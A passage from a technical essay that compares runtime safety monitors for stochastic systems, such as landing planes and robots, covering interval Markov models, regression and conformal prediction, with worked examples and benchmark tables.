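The paper illustrates the calculation with a three-state model. The system starts in $s_0$, which produces the observation "blue", while $s_1$ and $s_2$ produce "orange". The system must never enter $s_2$, and the horizon is one step. From $s_0$ the system moves to $s_1$ with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and to $s_2$ with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The highest possible risks are therefore 0.3 in $s_0$, 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_2$.

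After the trace blue, orange, the system must be in $s_1$ or $s_2$. Both states always produce "orange", so the observation doesn't distinguish them, and the risk is the probability of having moved to $s_2$. This probability lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the monitor returns 0.3.

A small change to the example shows how observations alter the answer. Suppose $s_1$ produced "orange" only half the time. The same trace would then point more strongly to $s_2$. If the system moves to $s_2$ with probability $p$, the risk becomes

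$$\frac{p}{p + 0.5\,(1-p)},$$

which is 0.18 for $p$ = 0.1 and 0.46 for $p$ = 0.3.

Larger models have thousands of intervals, too many to try every combination. Skurka and colleagues therefore adapt a method that Junges and colleagues developed for nondeterministic systems. They copy every state for each position in the trace and add two end states, one for a violation and one for safety. Each state at the end of the trace leads to the violation state with a probability equal to its risk. The monitor outputs the highest possible probability of reaching the violation state, given the observations. Model-checking algorithms can find the transition probabilities within the intervals that give this maximum, in time polynomial in the length of the trace.

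Because each position in the trace has its own copies, the opponent can choose different probabilities for the same transition at different steps, which a real system with fixed probabilities could not do. This extra freedom can only raise the result, so the result is conservative.

### Choosing where to sample

Ordinary runs seldom visit rare states, so the intervals around those states stay wide. The refinement procedure directs sampling towards them. In each round, it draws fresh traces and calculates the lowest and highest risk of each. If the average gap between the two is below a stopping threshold, which the researchers set between 0.001 and 0.1, learning ends. Otherwise, it samples more runs related to the traces whose gaps are too wide.

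Skurka and colleagues tried two ways of choosing those runs. The first cuts the trace at evenly spaced points, samples a state the system may have been in at each point, and starts new runs from those states. The second samples a state in which the trace may have ended and checks how wide its risk interval is. If the interval is wide, the model is poorly determined after the trace, so the new runs start where the trace ends; if it is narrow, the uncertainty lies earlier, so they start from the beginning. The second method did slightly better on average.

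Both need a simulator that can start from any chosen state, so recordings of real flights are not enough. The procedure is called conformance testing, but it measures only how tightly the data constrain the risk. It does not compare predicted violations with observed ones, so a model that lacks an important variable can still pass.

### Benchmarks and rivals

The researchers adapted six models from earlier work. The airport models describe a landing plane and its perception module, and version B has a larger model of the sensor noise. In the evasion models, one robot observes another's position, and the risk is a collision. Snakes and ladders is a sanity check in which a "violation" means that the player reaches the final square.

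| Model | States | Transitions | Observations per trace | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 502 | 15 | 5 |
| Evasion 5-3 | 1,001 | 3,878 | 10 | 20 |
| Evasion 6-3 | 2,161 | 8,667 | 12 | 20 |
| Airport A, small | 1,170 | 5,557 | 15 | 25 |
| Airport A, large | 10,760 | 56,577 | 125 | 35 |
| Airport B, large | 21,520 | 152,170 | 125 | 35 |

Four of the models (snakes and ladders, evasion 6-3, the small airport and airport B) also have a coarse variant, in which the learner receives only some of the state variables. The convergence proof doesn't apply to the coarse variants, but they are probably closer to practice, where nobody is sure of having listed every relevant variable.

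The regression monitor uses scikit-learn's stochastic-gradient-descent regressor, and the conformal monitor follows the 2021 design. The researchers trained both monitors once, on as many samples as the refinement procedure had used in total. On the small airport, that was about 1.6 million visited states, or about 40,000 runs of 40 steps, so the conformal monitor had nearly as much data as the 50,000 windows in its original experiments. The researchers ran every method ten times on each benchmark and tested it on 500 traces, or on 200 for the two large airports because of memory limits.

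### Error rates across thresholds

Skurka and colleagues print the area under each curve of error rate against alarm threshold. These are the areas for three of the benchmarks, with FN for false negatives and FP for false positives:

| Monitor | Small airport, FN | Small airport, FP | Coarse small airport, FN | Coarse small airport, FP | Coarse snakes and ladders, FN | Coarse snakes and ladders, FP |
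|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.725 | 0.164 | 0.713 | 0.167 | 0.689 | 0.043 |
| Interval model | 0.713 | 0.174 | 0.675 | 0.197 | 0.671 | 0.053 |
| Regression | 0.748 | 0.165 | 0.754 | 0.172 | 0.866 | 0.063 |
| Conformal | 0.383 | 0.503 | 0.317 | 0.591 | 0.506 | 0.493 |

The areas have a simple meaning. A trace on which the monitor returns 0.3 triggers an alarm at every threshold below 0.3, which is 30 per cent of the range. The area under the false positive curve is therefore the monitor's average output on safe traces, and the area under the false negative curve is one minus its average output on unsafe traces. (This assumes that an unsafe trace is one whose run went on to a violation. The paper does not spell this out.)

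On the small airport, the ideal monitor returns an average of 0.164 for runs that stay safe and 0.275 for runs that end in a violation. The two averages are close because the future is uncertain, so even the best monitor can separate the cases only a little. The ideal monitor's overall average must equal the share of runs that end in a violation, so that share is about 18 per cent.

The interval model comes very close, at 0.174 and 0.287. Its false negative rate is below the ideal monitor's at all thresholds on every benchmark in Skurka and colleagues' main comparison except coarse snakes and ladders, where it is sometimes higher.

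Regression is close on the small airport too, at 0.165 and 0.252, and its overall average matches the true frequency of violations. But it separates safe from unsafe runs less well, and its curves are too smooth to follow the ideal ones. It does much worse on coarse snakes and ladders, where its average output on unsafe traces is 0.134, compared with 0.311 for the ideal monitor. At many thresholds, it would therefore miss unsafe traces that the ideal monitor catches.

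The conformal monitor instead overestimates risk. On the small airport, its output averages 0.503 on safe traces and 0.617 on unsafe ones, or about 0.52 overall, although only 18 per cent of runs end in a violation. Skurka and colleagues conclude that the model-free monitors lack accuracy and compromise safety. The safety criticism fits regression, but the conformal monitor's problem is false alarms. Averaged over thresholds, it misses fewer unsafe traces than the ideal monitor does.

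If outputs are simply too high, a designer can raise the threshold, but plots against the threshold don't show how much this would help. On the small airport, the conformal monitor's two averages differ by 0.114, about the same as the ideal monitor's 0.111. This is mildly encouraging, though less so if the individual outputs are widely scattered. On coarse snakes and ladders, the averages are 0.493 and 0.494. A monitor that ignored the observations and always returned 0.5 would do about as well, and changing the threshold would not help.

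### What caution costs

To test whether the intervals were useful, the researchers also learned ordinary hidden Markov models, which used plain frequencies as probabilities. On evasion 5-3, the ordinary model's areas were 0.761 and 0.171, almost the same as the ideal monitor's 0.761 and 0.170. It underestimated the risk on nearly half the traces, but usually by very little. The interval model's areas were 0.706 and 0.214. It almost never underestimated the risk, but it raised more false alarms.

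The ordinary model was more accurate than the interval model on this benchmark. The argument for intervals concerns rare situations, and to demonstrate it, Skurka and colleagues built an extra benchmark, unlikely-15, with fifteen sections that the system seldom enters. With only a few samples from each section, the ordinary model sometimes assigned a low risk to high-risk traces, whereas the interval model kept wide intervals there and overestimated the risk. The benchmark was designed to produce this failure in the ordinary model, so its results don't show how often the failure occurs in real systems.

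The benefit of refinement varied by benchmark. On coarse evasion 6-3, it reduced the average distance to the ideal monitor from 0.075 to 0.047, and it matched the best result of undirected sampling after exploring about two thirds as many states. On the small airport, the distance fell only from 0.014 to 0.012.

### Large models and computing time

No method produced a reasonable monitor for the large airports. Runs on the full version of airport B did not finish within the 12-hour limit. On airport A and the coarse version of airport B, every method's outputs were far from the ideal values. Skurka and colleagues suspect that their stopping thresholds were too loose and that violations were much rarer in these models. They draw no strong conclusions from these results, so the evidence for learning a model comes from systems with about 2,000 states or fewer.

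For evasion 6-3, with a stopping threshold of 0.1, they report these times:

| Monitor | Training | One prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Interval model | 110 s (220 s without refinement) | 20 ms |
| Ordinary hidden Markov model | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Conformal | 345 s, on a graphics processor | 1.6 ms |

The interval model is the slowest at runtime, although 20 milliseconds is fast enough for many systems, and the researchers did not try to optimise it. Regression was faster than the model-based monitors, as is usually argued of model-free monitors, but the conformal monitor took about as long per prediction as the ordinary hidden Markov model.

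### Does the deterministic design explain the conformal result?

Skurka and colleagues attribute the errors to the monitor's deterministic design in one sentence, without describing a mechanism. The design does not match stochastic systems, since the single-run labels of Cairoli and colleagues rely on deterministic dynamics. Whether this mismatch caused these particular errors depends on how Skurka and colleagues labelled the training data and how they converted the monitor's output into a risk, and their paper describes neither step.

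If each training run was labelled with its own outcome, 18 per cent of the labels on the small airport would have been "unsafe". The 2021 networks train with cross-entropy, a loss that is smallest when the output equals the true frequency of each label given the input, so their outputs should move towards the ideal monitor's values even when the dynamics are random. If the monitor returned only the more likely label, it would output "safe" for most traces, because the ideal risk is well below one half on average even for unsafe traces. That would produce many missed violations and few false alarms, the reverse of what happened.

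A different labelling, based on the 2021 paper's formal definition, would support the researchers' explanation. That definition counts a state as unsafe if the system "admit[s] a trajectory" from it to an unsafe state. A deterministic system has only one trajectory from each state, so the label records what will happen. In a random system, a great many states allow some run that ends in a collision. A monitor trained on that definition would therefore raise far too many alarms, and the deterministic design would be the direct cause.

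The errors could also have come from converting the 2021 monitor's outputs into a risk, since none of those outputs is the probability of a violation. Skurka and colleagues say that their experiment used a neural network to estimate the risk and conformal prediction to validate it. Their review of related work describes a different procedure, in which the network estimates the state and conformal prediction estimates the risk. They don't explain in either passage how they obtained the number between 0 and 1.

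The choice of conversion matters a great deal. Conformal p-values of the true label are spread evenly between 0 and 1 by construction. If Skurka and colleagues used one minus the p-value of "safe", then on a system where most traces are safe, this number would average roughly 0.5 on the safe ones, however low the risk. The observed averages on safe traces are 0.503, 0.493 and 0.591. Two of the three fit this guess well, but other conversions could give similar figures, such as treating every ambiguous set {safe, unsafe} as a risk of 0.5. The prediction time of 1.6 milliseconds also falls within the 0.3 to 2 milliseconds that Cairoli and colleagues needed to calculate confidence and credibility, but this is weak evidence, since a single call to a network on a graphics processor can take as long. The code that Skurka and colleagues released with the paper should show which conversion they used.

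The researchers could have tested the explanation directly by rerunning all the monitors with the same noisy perception module but a vehicle that followed a fixed program, so that the current state determined the future. They did not run such a version of any benchmark. If the conformal monitor had become accurate, random dynamics would be the likely cause of its excess alarms. If it had still raised too many, the cause would lie in the conversion, the training or the type of network.

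The comparison also did not include a conformal method made for random dynamics. The 2022 quantile monitor was available, but it assumes a known state, so it would have had to be adapted for the airport and evasion benchmarks, which hide part of the state. Running the same neural network without the conformal step would have been simpler and would have shown whether the high values came from the network or from the conformal calculation.

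The format of the comparison puts the conformal monitor at a further disadvantage. Much of its success in 2021 came from rejecting doubtful predictions, but curves of alarm rates against thresholds cannot show rejections. However, with futures this uncertain, the monitor might have rejected its predictions for most traces, leaving the pilot with few usable predictions.

Regression does not assume deterministic dynamics, yet Skurka and colleagues find that it "similarly struggle[s] with accuracy". Some of the model-free monitors' disadvantage must therefore come from something other than that assumption. For regression, the limited flexibility of the fitted function is an obvious possible cause. The difference in what the learners received could also have contributed, for both regression and conformal prediction.

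### How strong is the case for a model?

Skurka and colleagues argue for model-based monitors because a learned model needs fewer samples for the same accuracy, as researchers have also found in reinforcement learning, and because a model with intervals can be made cautious where data are scarce. A function fitted directly from observations to a number has no comparable record of which situations were rare in the data.

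The experiments support both claims for small systems whose structure is known. They do not show how much of the advantage in accuracy comes from the method itself, because the Markov learner started with the complete list of states and possible transitions. For the small airport, it had to estimate 5,557 transition probabilities from around 1.6 million visited states, an average of nearly 300 visits per transition. A regression monitor has to learn how fifteen noisy reports relate to an event up to 25 steps later without this knowledge. Using prior knowledge is reasonable when an engineer has it, but it gave the Markov learner more information than the regression monitors had, even with the same number of samples.

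The coarse variants remove some of the state variables given to the interval model, and it still outperformed the other methods on them. But it was still given the remaining variables and how they could change. A fairer test of learning from data alone would require the learner to infer the states too. Baum-Welch, the standard algorithm for this, is highly sensitive to its starting values, according to Skurka and colleagues.

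A learned model also has to remain valid after training. The conformance test runs only during learning, and the method does not check at runtime whether the real vehicle still moves as the simulated one did. Such a check could start from the filter, which calculates how probable each new observation is. A long series of improbable observations would suggest that the model no longer fits, as a rising rejection rate might for the conformal monitor.

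In the extreme case, the model gives a trace probability zero, perhaps because the vehicle made a move missing from the list of transitions. The risk formula then divides zero by zero. Junges and colleagues define 0/0 as 0, which is harmless in their proofs because every trace there comes from the model. In a working monitor, this convention would assign zero risk to a situation nobody had foreseen, so such traces should trigger an alarm instead.

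## Why a safe-or-unsafe label fails when the future is random

When the dynamics are random, the coverage guarantee of a label-predicting monitor, like that of Cairoli and colleagues, still holds, but a pilot may learn very little from it about the danger. An invented example with only two types of situation shows why.

### A perfect classifier that misses every violation

In 90 per cent of a plane's approaches (type A), the vehicle by the runway is parked and empty, so the risk is 0. In the other 10 per cent (type B), a driver is at the wheel, and the approach ends in a violation with probability 0.3. The monitor can always tell the two types apart, and its classifier gives "unsafe" the correct probability in each, 0 in type A and 0.3 in type B. Nobody could improve on these probabilities without knowing what the driver will do.

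With the usual score for classifiers, one minus the probability given to the true label, a large calibration set looks like this:

| Type and outcome | Share of examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, safe | 90% | 0 |
| B, safe | 7% | 0.3 |
| B, unsafe | 3% | 0.7 |

For 95 per cent coverage, the threshold is the smallest score with at least 95 per cent of the examples at or below it. Only 90 per cent of the examples have a score of 0, but 97 per cent have a score of 0.3 or less, so the threshold is 0.3. The prediction set keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.7. In type B, this includes "safe", with a probability of 0.7, but not "unsafe", with 0.3. The monitor returns {safe} on every approach. Its coverage is 97 per cent, above the 95 per cent target, but its false negative rate is 100 per cent because it misses every approach that turns out to be unsafe.

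Breaking ties between scores at random, as Cairoli and colleagues do in their 2023 tutorial, would not fix the problem. It would bring coverage here down to exactly 95 per cent. The set in type B would then be {safe} five times out of seven and empty the other two, but it would never contain "unsafe". Treating the empty sets as alarms wouldn't help much, since they would come up just as often before a safe landing as before a violation.

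Suppose the airport gets busier and type B makes up 20 per cent of approaches. Safe outcomes in type B are now 14 per cent of the examples and violations 6 per cent. Only 94 per cent of examples have a score of 0.3 or less, so the threshold rises to 0.7 and the set in type B becomes {safe, unsafe}. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the set contains "unsafe", it goes from missing every violation to missing none, even though each driver is as dangerous as before. The change happens when type B passes one sixth of all approaches, because violations, which are 30 per cent of type B, then pass 5 per cent of all examples, the tolerated error rate.

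A general limit explains both results. If a share $\pi$ of all cases is unsafe and the sets may omit the true label in a share $\alpha$ of cases, they can omit "unsafe" in up to $\alpha/\pi$ of the unsafe cases. When $\alpha$ is 5 per cent and $\pi$ is 3 per cent, they can omit it in every unsafe case. On the small airport of Skurka and colleagues, about 18 per cent of runs end in a violation, so the limit with the same $\alpha$ would be 28 per cent. Most unsafe traces there would have "unsafe" in their sets, probably alongside "safe".

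### A p-value is not a risk

The p-value of "unsafe" in type B is the share of calibration scores that are at least 0.7. It rises from 0.03 to 0.06 when type B goes from 10 to 20 per cent of approaches, although the risk stays at 0.3. A type of situation that made up 30 per cent of approaches and had a risk of 0.1 would also have a p-value of 0.03.

The p-value measures how unusual a violation here would be among all the calibration examples, most of which come from situations with no danger. It doesn't measure the risk, which is how often situations like this one end in a violation. Confidence is one minus the smaller p-value, so it doesn't measure the risk either. In type B, the monitor predicts "safe" with a confidence of 0.97 and is wrong three times in ten.

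Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2014), in *From conformal to probabilistic prediction*, note the objection that p-values are harder to interpret than probabilities and harder to use in decisions. They propose a way to convert p-values into probabilities. In the example, their method computes the p-value of "unsafe" by comparing each approach only with the unsafe calibration examples, breaking ties at random. In type A the p-value is 0, because every unsafe example fits the label better than the new approach does. In type B every unsafe example ties with the new approach, so the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Type B makes up 10 per cent of approaches, and spreading them evenly over that range gives a density of 0.1. Dividing the overall share of violations by this density gives 0.03/0.1 = 0.3, the true risk in type B.

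With real data, the density has to be estimated, and Vovk and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion loses conformal prediction's automatic guarantee. On a set of handwritten digits, their converted probabilities were still more accurate than a standard method's, with an average log loss of 0.050 versus 0.064.

The two quantities can easily be confused. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for test pilots performing manoeuvres in an aircraft whose exact handling nobody knows yet. The monitor uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, and compares this prediction with states from earlier safe and unsafe simulated runs. It shows the pilot a p-value, which the paper calls a "calibrated scalar measure of risk".

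The researchers calibrated this number on 50 unsafe runs. A value of 0.6 means that, a quarter of a second before failing, about 60 per cent of those runs looked no more dangerous than the present flight does. The value is not the probability of failure. If only one flight in a thousand failed, most flights that reached 0.6 might still end safely. The alarm rule is still sound. If a pilot aborts whenever the value reaches 0.05, the warning will, on average, be late or absent in at most 5 per cent of failing flights. In the researchers' simulations, the miss rates stayed below the chosen limits.

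### When something the monitor observes decides the outcome

Suppose instead that the vehicle in type B follows a program rather than having a driver. Three in ten of these vehicles have a program that takes them into the plane's path, and the monitor can read the program. Violations still occur in 3 per cent of all approaches. But a perfect classifier now always gives the correct label a probability of 1, so every score is 0, the threshold is 0, and each set contains only the correct label. The p-value of "unsafe" is 1 before a violation and practically 0 otherwise, so here it matches the risk.

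Cairoli and colleagues designed their monitor for this kind of system, where a guarantee about labels is also a guarantee about safety. With a random driver, the guarantee still covers the labels of individual runs, but not the risk of an unsafe run.

So far this supports the explanation that Skurka and colleagues gave for their results, that the monitor was designed for deterministic dynamics, but the monitor can fail in the same way on a deterministic system. Suppose the programmed vehicle's program is hidden from the monitor. The dynamics are still deterministic, but the monitor receives the same observations, followed by the same outcomes in the same proportions, as with the random driver, so the two systems can't be told apart from the data. The classifier, the scores and the sets are therefore identical, and the monitor again misses every violation.

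An intermediate case is a sensor that reads the program correctly nine times out of ten. The risk is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79, when the sensor reports a dangerous program, and 0.03/0.66, or about 0.05, when it reports a harmless one. With a coverage target of 98 per cent, the monitor returns {unsafe} after the first reading and {safe} after the second, and it catches 90 per cent of violations. With a target of 95 per cent, it returns an empty set after the dangerous reading, much like the empty sets on the helicopter model. With the random driver, the monitor would return {safe, unsafe} in all of type B at the 98 per cent target.

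How well a safe-or-unsafe label works depends on how far the observations determine the outcome, and deterministic dynamics are only one of the things that help. The readings in Cairoli and colleagues' tests were noisy but usually left little doubt about the outcome, whereas the airport benchmarks combine noisy readings with random movement. The flight-test monitor falls between these cases. Once the aircraft's parameters are fixed, the manoeuvre has only one possible outcome, but the monitor isn't given those parameters, and recent readings provide only partial information about them.

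### Uncertainty that more data cannot remove

Statisticians call uncertainty reducible, or epistemic, if it comes from having too little data, and irreducible, or aleatoric, if it would remain with unlimited data. The classifier in the example is already perfect, so all the uncertainty in type B is irreducible.

However, this uncertainty is irreducible only for a monitor with those particular observations. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example in which two classes overlap when the learner has one variable but separate completely when it has two. The vehicle's program is like that second variable. With more variables, though, the learner has to fit a more complicated function and needs more data to do so.

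According to *JUCAL* (2026), more examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more measurements per example reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The second effect holds only on average, since an extra measurement can make a particular case less certain. A monitor with no measurement of whether the vehicle has a driver would put the risk at 0.03 on every approach. Adding that measurement lowers the risk to 0 in type A but raises it to 0.3 in type B, where the outcome becomes much harder to predict.

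This matters for the active learning in neural predictive monitoring. If a prediction is uncertain because there is too little training data, simulating more cases like it is worthwhile. In type B, this would waste simulation time, because another 50,000 labelled approaches would leave the probability at 0.3. An engineer can't tell these situations apart from the prediction set {safe, unsafe} alone, because it can result from either a poorly trained network or a driver who hasn't yet decided.

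### Calibrating on unsafe cases alone

There is an obvious reply to the example. The monitor missed every violation because safe examples dominated the calibration set, so the engineer should calibrate on the unsafe ones alone. Label-conditional conformal prediction does this by computing a separate threshold for each label from the examples that have that label. It guarantees that

$$\Pr\big(\text{unsafe} \in C(x) \mid y = \text{unsafe}\big) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

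Angelopoulos and colleagues treat it as a special case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides the examples into groups by input, label or both and guarantees coverage in each group. (The groups have to be reasonably large, and no method can guarantee correct coverage at every single input, as Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues note in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025).)

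In the example, every unsafe calibration case has a score of 0.7, so 0.7 becomes the threshold for "unsafe". The prediction set now includes "unsafe" whenever that label's probability is at least 0.3, as it is for every type B approach. The monitor therefore catches every violation, whether type B makes up 10 or 20 per cent of approaches, which removes the worst fault of ordinary calibration.

The monitor catches all the violations but also raises false alarms. When 10 per cent of approaches are type B, it raises an alarm in 7 of every 97 safe approaches, a false positive rate of about 7 per cent, and 70 per cent of its alarms are false. No other monitor with these observations could catch all the violations with fewer false alarms, because the safe and unsafe approaches in type B look exactly alike. Raising an alarm in a random half of the type B approaches would halve the false alarms but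 catch only half the violations.

The new calibration does not recover the risk either. Without random tie-breaking, the p-value of "unsafe" in type B is now 1, because all the unsafe examples have the same score as the new case. If the risk in type B were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the p-value would still be 1 and the monitor would still raise an alarm every time. However, 99% of those alarms would be false.

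Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured both the failure and the remedy on real data from drug discovery. They trained classifiers to predict properties of molecules, used the same score as in the example, and aimed for 90 per cent coverage. Overall coverage looked fine. This is what happened to the rarer label, in per cent except for the set sizes:

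| Property | Share of the rarer label | Its coverage, one threshold | Its coverage, separate thresholds | Labels per set, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibition | 46 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 1.23, 1.23 |
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier | 23 | 64.8 | 90.3 | 1.05, 1.26 |
| Cellular stress response | 16 | 38.9 | 89.4 | 1.12, 1.49 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8 | 4.2 | 94.6 | 0.99, 1.75 |

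Simple arithmetic explains most of the gap. For the blood–brain barrier, coverage of the common label was 98.1 per cent, 8.1 points above the target. The common label was 3.26 times as frequent as the rare one, so coverage of the rare label had to be about 26 points below the target to keep the average at 90 per cent. The measured shortfall was 25 points. The classifiers' probabilities were reasonably accurate overall, so, as in the example, badly wrong probabilities did not cause the gap.

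Separate thresholds restored the coverage, but on the toxicity data the sets then contained 1.75 labels on average. Since there are only two labels, at least three quarters of the molecules must have received both, which is not very useful to a chemist deciding which molecules to discard. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) cites an earlier empirical study with the same pattern, in which ordinary calibration over-covered the common class and under-covered the rare one.

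### Guarantees on missed warnings

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, built warning systems for robots and drivers on this idea. They start from any existing predictor of the future, such as a program that forecasts where nearby cars will go. A surrogate safety score turns each forecast into a number, for instance the predicted distance to the nearest car, with lower numbers meaning more danger. A situation counts as unsafe if the true distance later falls below a limit $f_0$. The guarantee they want is

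$$\Pr\big(\text{warning} \mid \text{true safety score} < f_0\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon ,$$

which puts the false negative rate at $\epsilon$ or less.

The warning system collects the predicted scores of past situations that turned out to be unsafe. For a new situation, it computes the fraction of those scores that are lower than the new score, with a small correction for sample size and with ties broken at random. It gives a warning if the fraction is at most $1-\epsilon$, so it stays silent only when the new situation looks safer than nearly all the known unsafe ones. Luo and colleagues prove that with $m$ unsafe examples, the false negative rate is at most $\epsilon + 1/(m+1)$. The proof needs exchangeable data but makes no assumption about how good the forecasts are or whether the dynamics are random.

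To guarantee a total miss rate of at most 5 per cent, the system needs at least 20 unsafe examples, and Luo and colleagues recommend about 30. With too few, it has to warn in nearly every case. Luo and colleagues prove that with $m$ unsafe examples, any system that relies only on the order of the scores has a false positive rate of at least $1-(1+m)\epsilon$, which is 50 per cent for nine unsafe examples and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05.

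#### What the average hides

Luo and colleagues compare this with a standard statistical bound that needs about 600 unsafe examples for the same error rate at 95 per cent confidence. The comparison overstates their method's advantage, because 59 unsafe examples can be enough. If an engineer sets the threshold so that all 59 trigger a warning, there is 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, because 0.95 to the power 59 is just under 0.05. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a method of this type, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm by Tong and colleagues.

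The conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, while calibrating on 59 examples gives a stronger guarantee that holds, with 95 per cent confidence, for the particular monitor in the cockpit. If the threshold is set in the same way on only 20 examples, monitors meet the 5 per cent target on average, but more than a third of them would miss over 5 per cent of unsafe cases.

Missed warnings may also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. They take the low variance of the miss rate between random splits of their data as evidence against clustering. At a target of 6 per cent, the variance was 0.0014, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so one split could easily have missed 3 per cent of unsafe cases and another 9 per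 cent.

#### Driving and grasping

For the driving tests, Luo and colleagues used recorded traffic from two public datasets, nuScenes and Lyft, and an existing trajectory forecaster. They took one trajectory from each scene, because trajectories within a scene resemble each other, and averaged results over 100 random splits. The miss rates stayed within the theoretical bound with only 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. On nuScenes, the false positive rate was well below 1 per cent.

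Drivers don't behave deterministically, so this is good evidence that a yes-or-no warning can work even when the future is random. The forecasts must have separated the safe cases from the unsafe ones very well. But the test was easier than real driving in one respect, because unsafe cases were common. The nuScenes calibration split has 105 scenes, so about half the cases or more counted as unsafe. On a real road, where perhaps one situation in a thousand is unsafe, even a false positive rate of 1 per cent would mean about ten false alarms for every true one.

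Luo and colleagues also varied the proportion of unsafe cases by deleting safe examples from the calibration data. The results stayed about the same because the threshold depends only on the unsafe examples. For the same reason, the monitor in the two-type example didn't change when the airport got busier.

The other test used a robot gripper that should warn when it is about to fail to pick up an object. The surrogate score was a neural network's predicted probability of success. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, the system missed 5 per cent of failures and gave false alarms on 11 per cent of successful grasps. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, it missed 10 per cent of failures and the false alarms fell to 4 per cent.

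Then they replaced the network's output with random numbers. The guarantee on missed warnings still held, but the false positive rate rose to between 90 and 95 per cent. Mixing the output with some noise gave results between those of the original network and those of the random numbers. A score with no information can catch 95 per cent of failures only by raising an alarm in 95 per cent of all cases. Type B is a small example of the same problem, because nothing the monitor observes there separates the safe approaches from the unsafe ones.

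#### Learning from a few failures

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to cases where nobody can write down what "unsafe" means. A person watches the robot, often in simulation, and stops any run that looks dangerous. The monitor stores the last state of each stopped run and raises an alarm when a new state comes close enough to one of them. A version of conformal prediction that reuses the same examples sets the alarm distance, so none have to be held back for calibration, which is valuable when there may be only 25 failures to learn from.

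Their guarantee allows for stochastic dynamics and applies to whole runs: at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of unsafe runs pass without an alarm. If 3 per cent of runs become unsafe and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, then at most 0.3 per cent of all runs become unsafe without warning. But if the stored states are the ones where the run had already become unsafe, the alarm may come too late to act on. To avoid this, the person can stop runs early, or the engineer can store a state from several steps before the failure, as the flight-test monitor does when it goes back a quarter of a second.

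All these methods need examples of failure. An engineer who has only successful runs can still calibrate a monitor, but the guarantee then limits false alarms and not missed failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states this limitation for a robot failure detector, where guaranteeing detection would require failure data or assumptions about what the failures look like.

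Even with plenty of failures to learn from, a guarantee on missed warnings isn't enough to decide whether to act on an alarm. Suppose a violation is fifty times as bad as going around. The pilot should then go around when the risk is above 0.02. In type B, that means going around if the risk is 0.3 but landing if it is 0.01. A monitor calibrated on unsafe cases raises the same alarm either way, so the pilot needs an estimate of the risk.

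## Regression monitors: estimating the probability of a violation

A regression monitor directly estimates the probability of a violation. An engineer records many runs, labels each run 1 if it ended in a violation and 0 otherwise, and fits a function that predicts the label from the observations. In principle, this also works for systems with random dynamics.

### Why squared error leads to the risk

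Take all the runs that produce the same observations $\tau$. Their outcome $Y$ is 1 with probability $R$, the risk given those observations, and 0 otherwise. If the monitor returns $m$, its expected squared error on these runs is

$$R\,(1-m)^2 + (1-R)\,m^2 = (m-R)^2 + R\,(1-R).$$

As with the ideal monitor, only the first term depends on the output, so the expected error is smallest when $m = R$. In type B of the earlier example, where a driver is at the wheel and the risk is 0.3, the expected squared error is 0.21 for an output of 0.3, 0.25 for an output of 0.5, and 0.30 for an output of 0.

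Training a regression monitor requires knowing only how each run ended, not the true probability of a violation for each training example. With enough runs and a flexible enough function, the fitted monitor approaches the ideal one, which returns that probability.

The choice of loss matters because a monitor trained with absolute error would return 0 for every type B approach. Its expected loss is $R + m(1-2R)$, which is smallest at $m = 0$ whenever the risk $R$ is below one half.

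### Where a linear function goes wrong

The simplest regression monitor is linear. It gives each observation a weight and adds up the results, so a report contributes the same amount whatever the other reports were. Suppose that a single report of the vehicle at M is usually a sensor error, but two in a row mean that it really is there. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit looks like this:

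| Reports of M | True risk | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Only the earlier one | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Only the later one | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The monitor's outputs are correct only on average; each one is wrong, and more data would not help. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor never raises an alarm. At 0.1, it raises an alarm in three of the four cases, and two of those three are fairly safe.

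One of the outputs is negative, so it can't be a probability. Logistic regression avoids this by passing the weighted sum through a curve that stays between 0 and 1. In this example it also fits much better, with outputs of about 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.56. But if an engineer codes the positions R, M and L as 0, 1 and 2, the output of either method can only rise or fall steadily from R to L, so neither can give M the highest probability of a violation. Giving each position its own 0/1 input solves that problem, and adding inputs for pairs of reports captures some combinations. Capturing all of them isn't feasible, since fifteen reports with three possible values each can form about 14 million strings.

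A regression monitor may also fail to learn to predict rare violations. If one approach in a thousand has a risk of 0.5 and the rest have none, a monitor that predicts zero risk for every approach adds only 0.00025 to its average squared error. A training procedure that stops early or penalises large weights may never correct such a small error. Forty thousand runs would also contain only about 20 violations to learn from.

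### The regressor in the 2026 comparison

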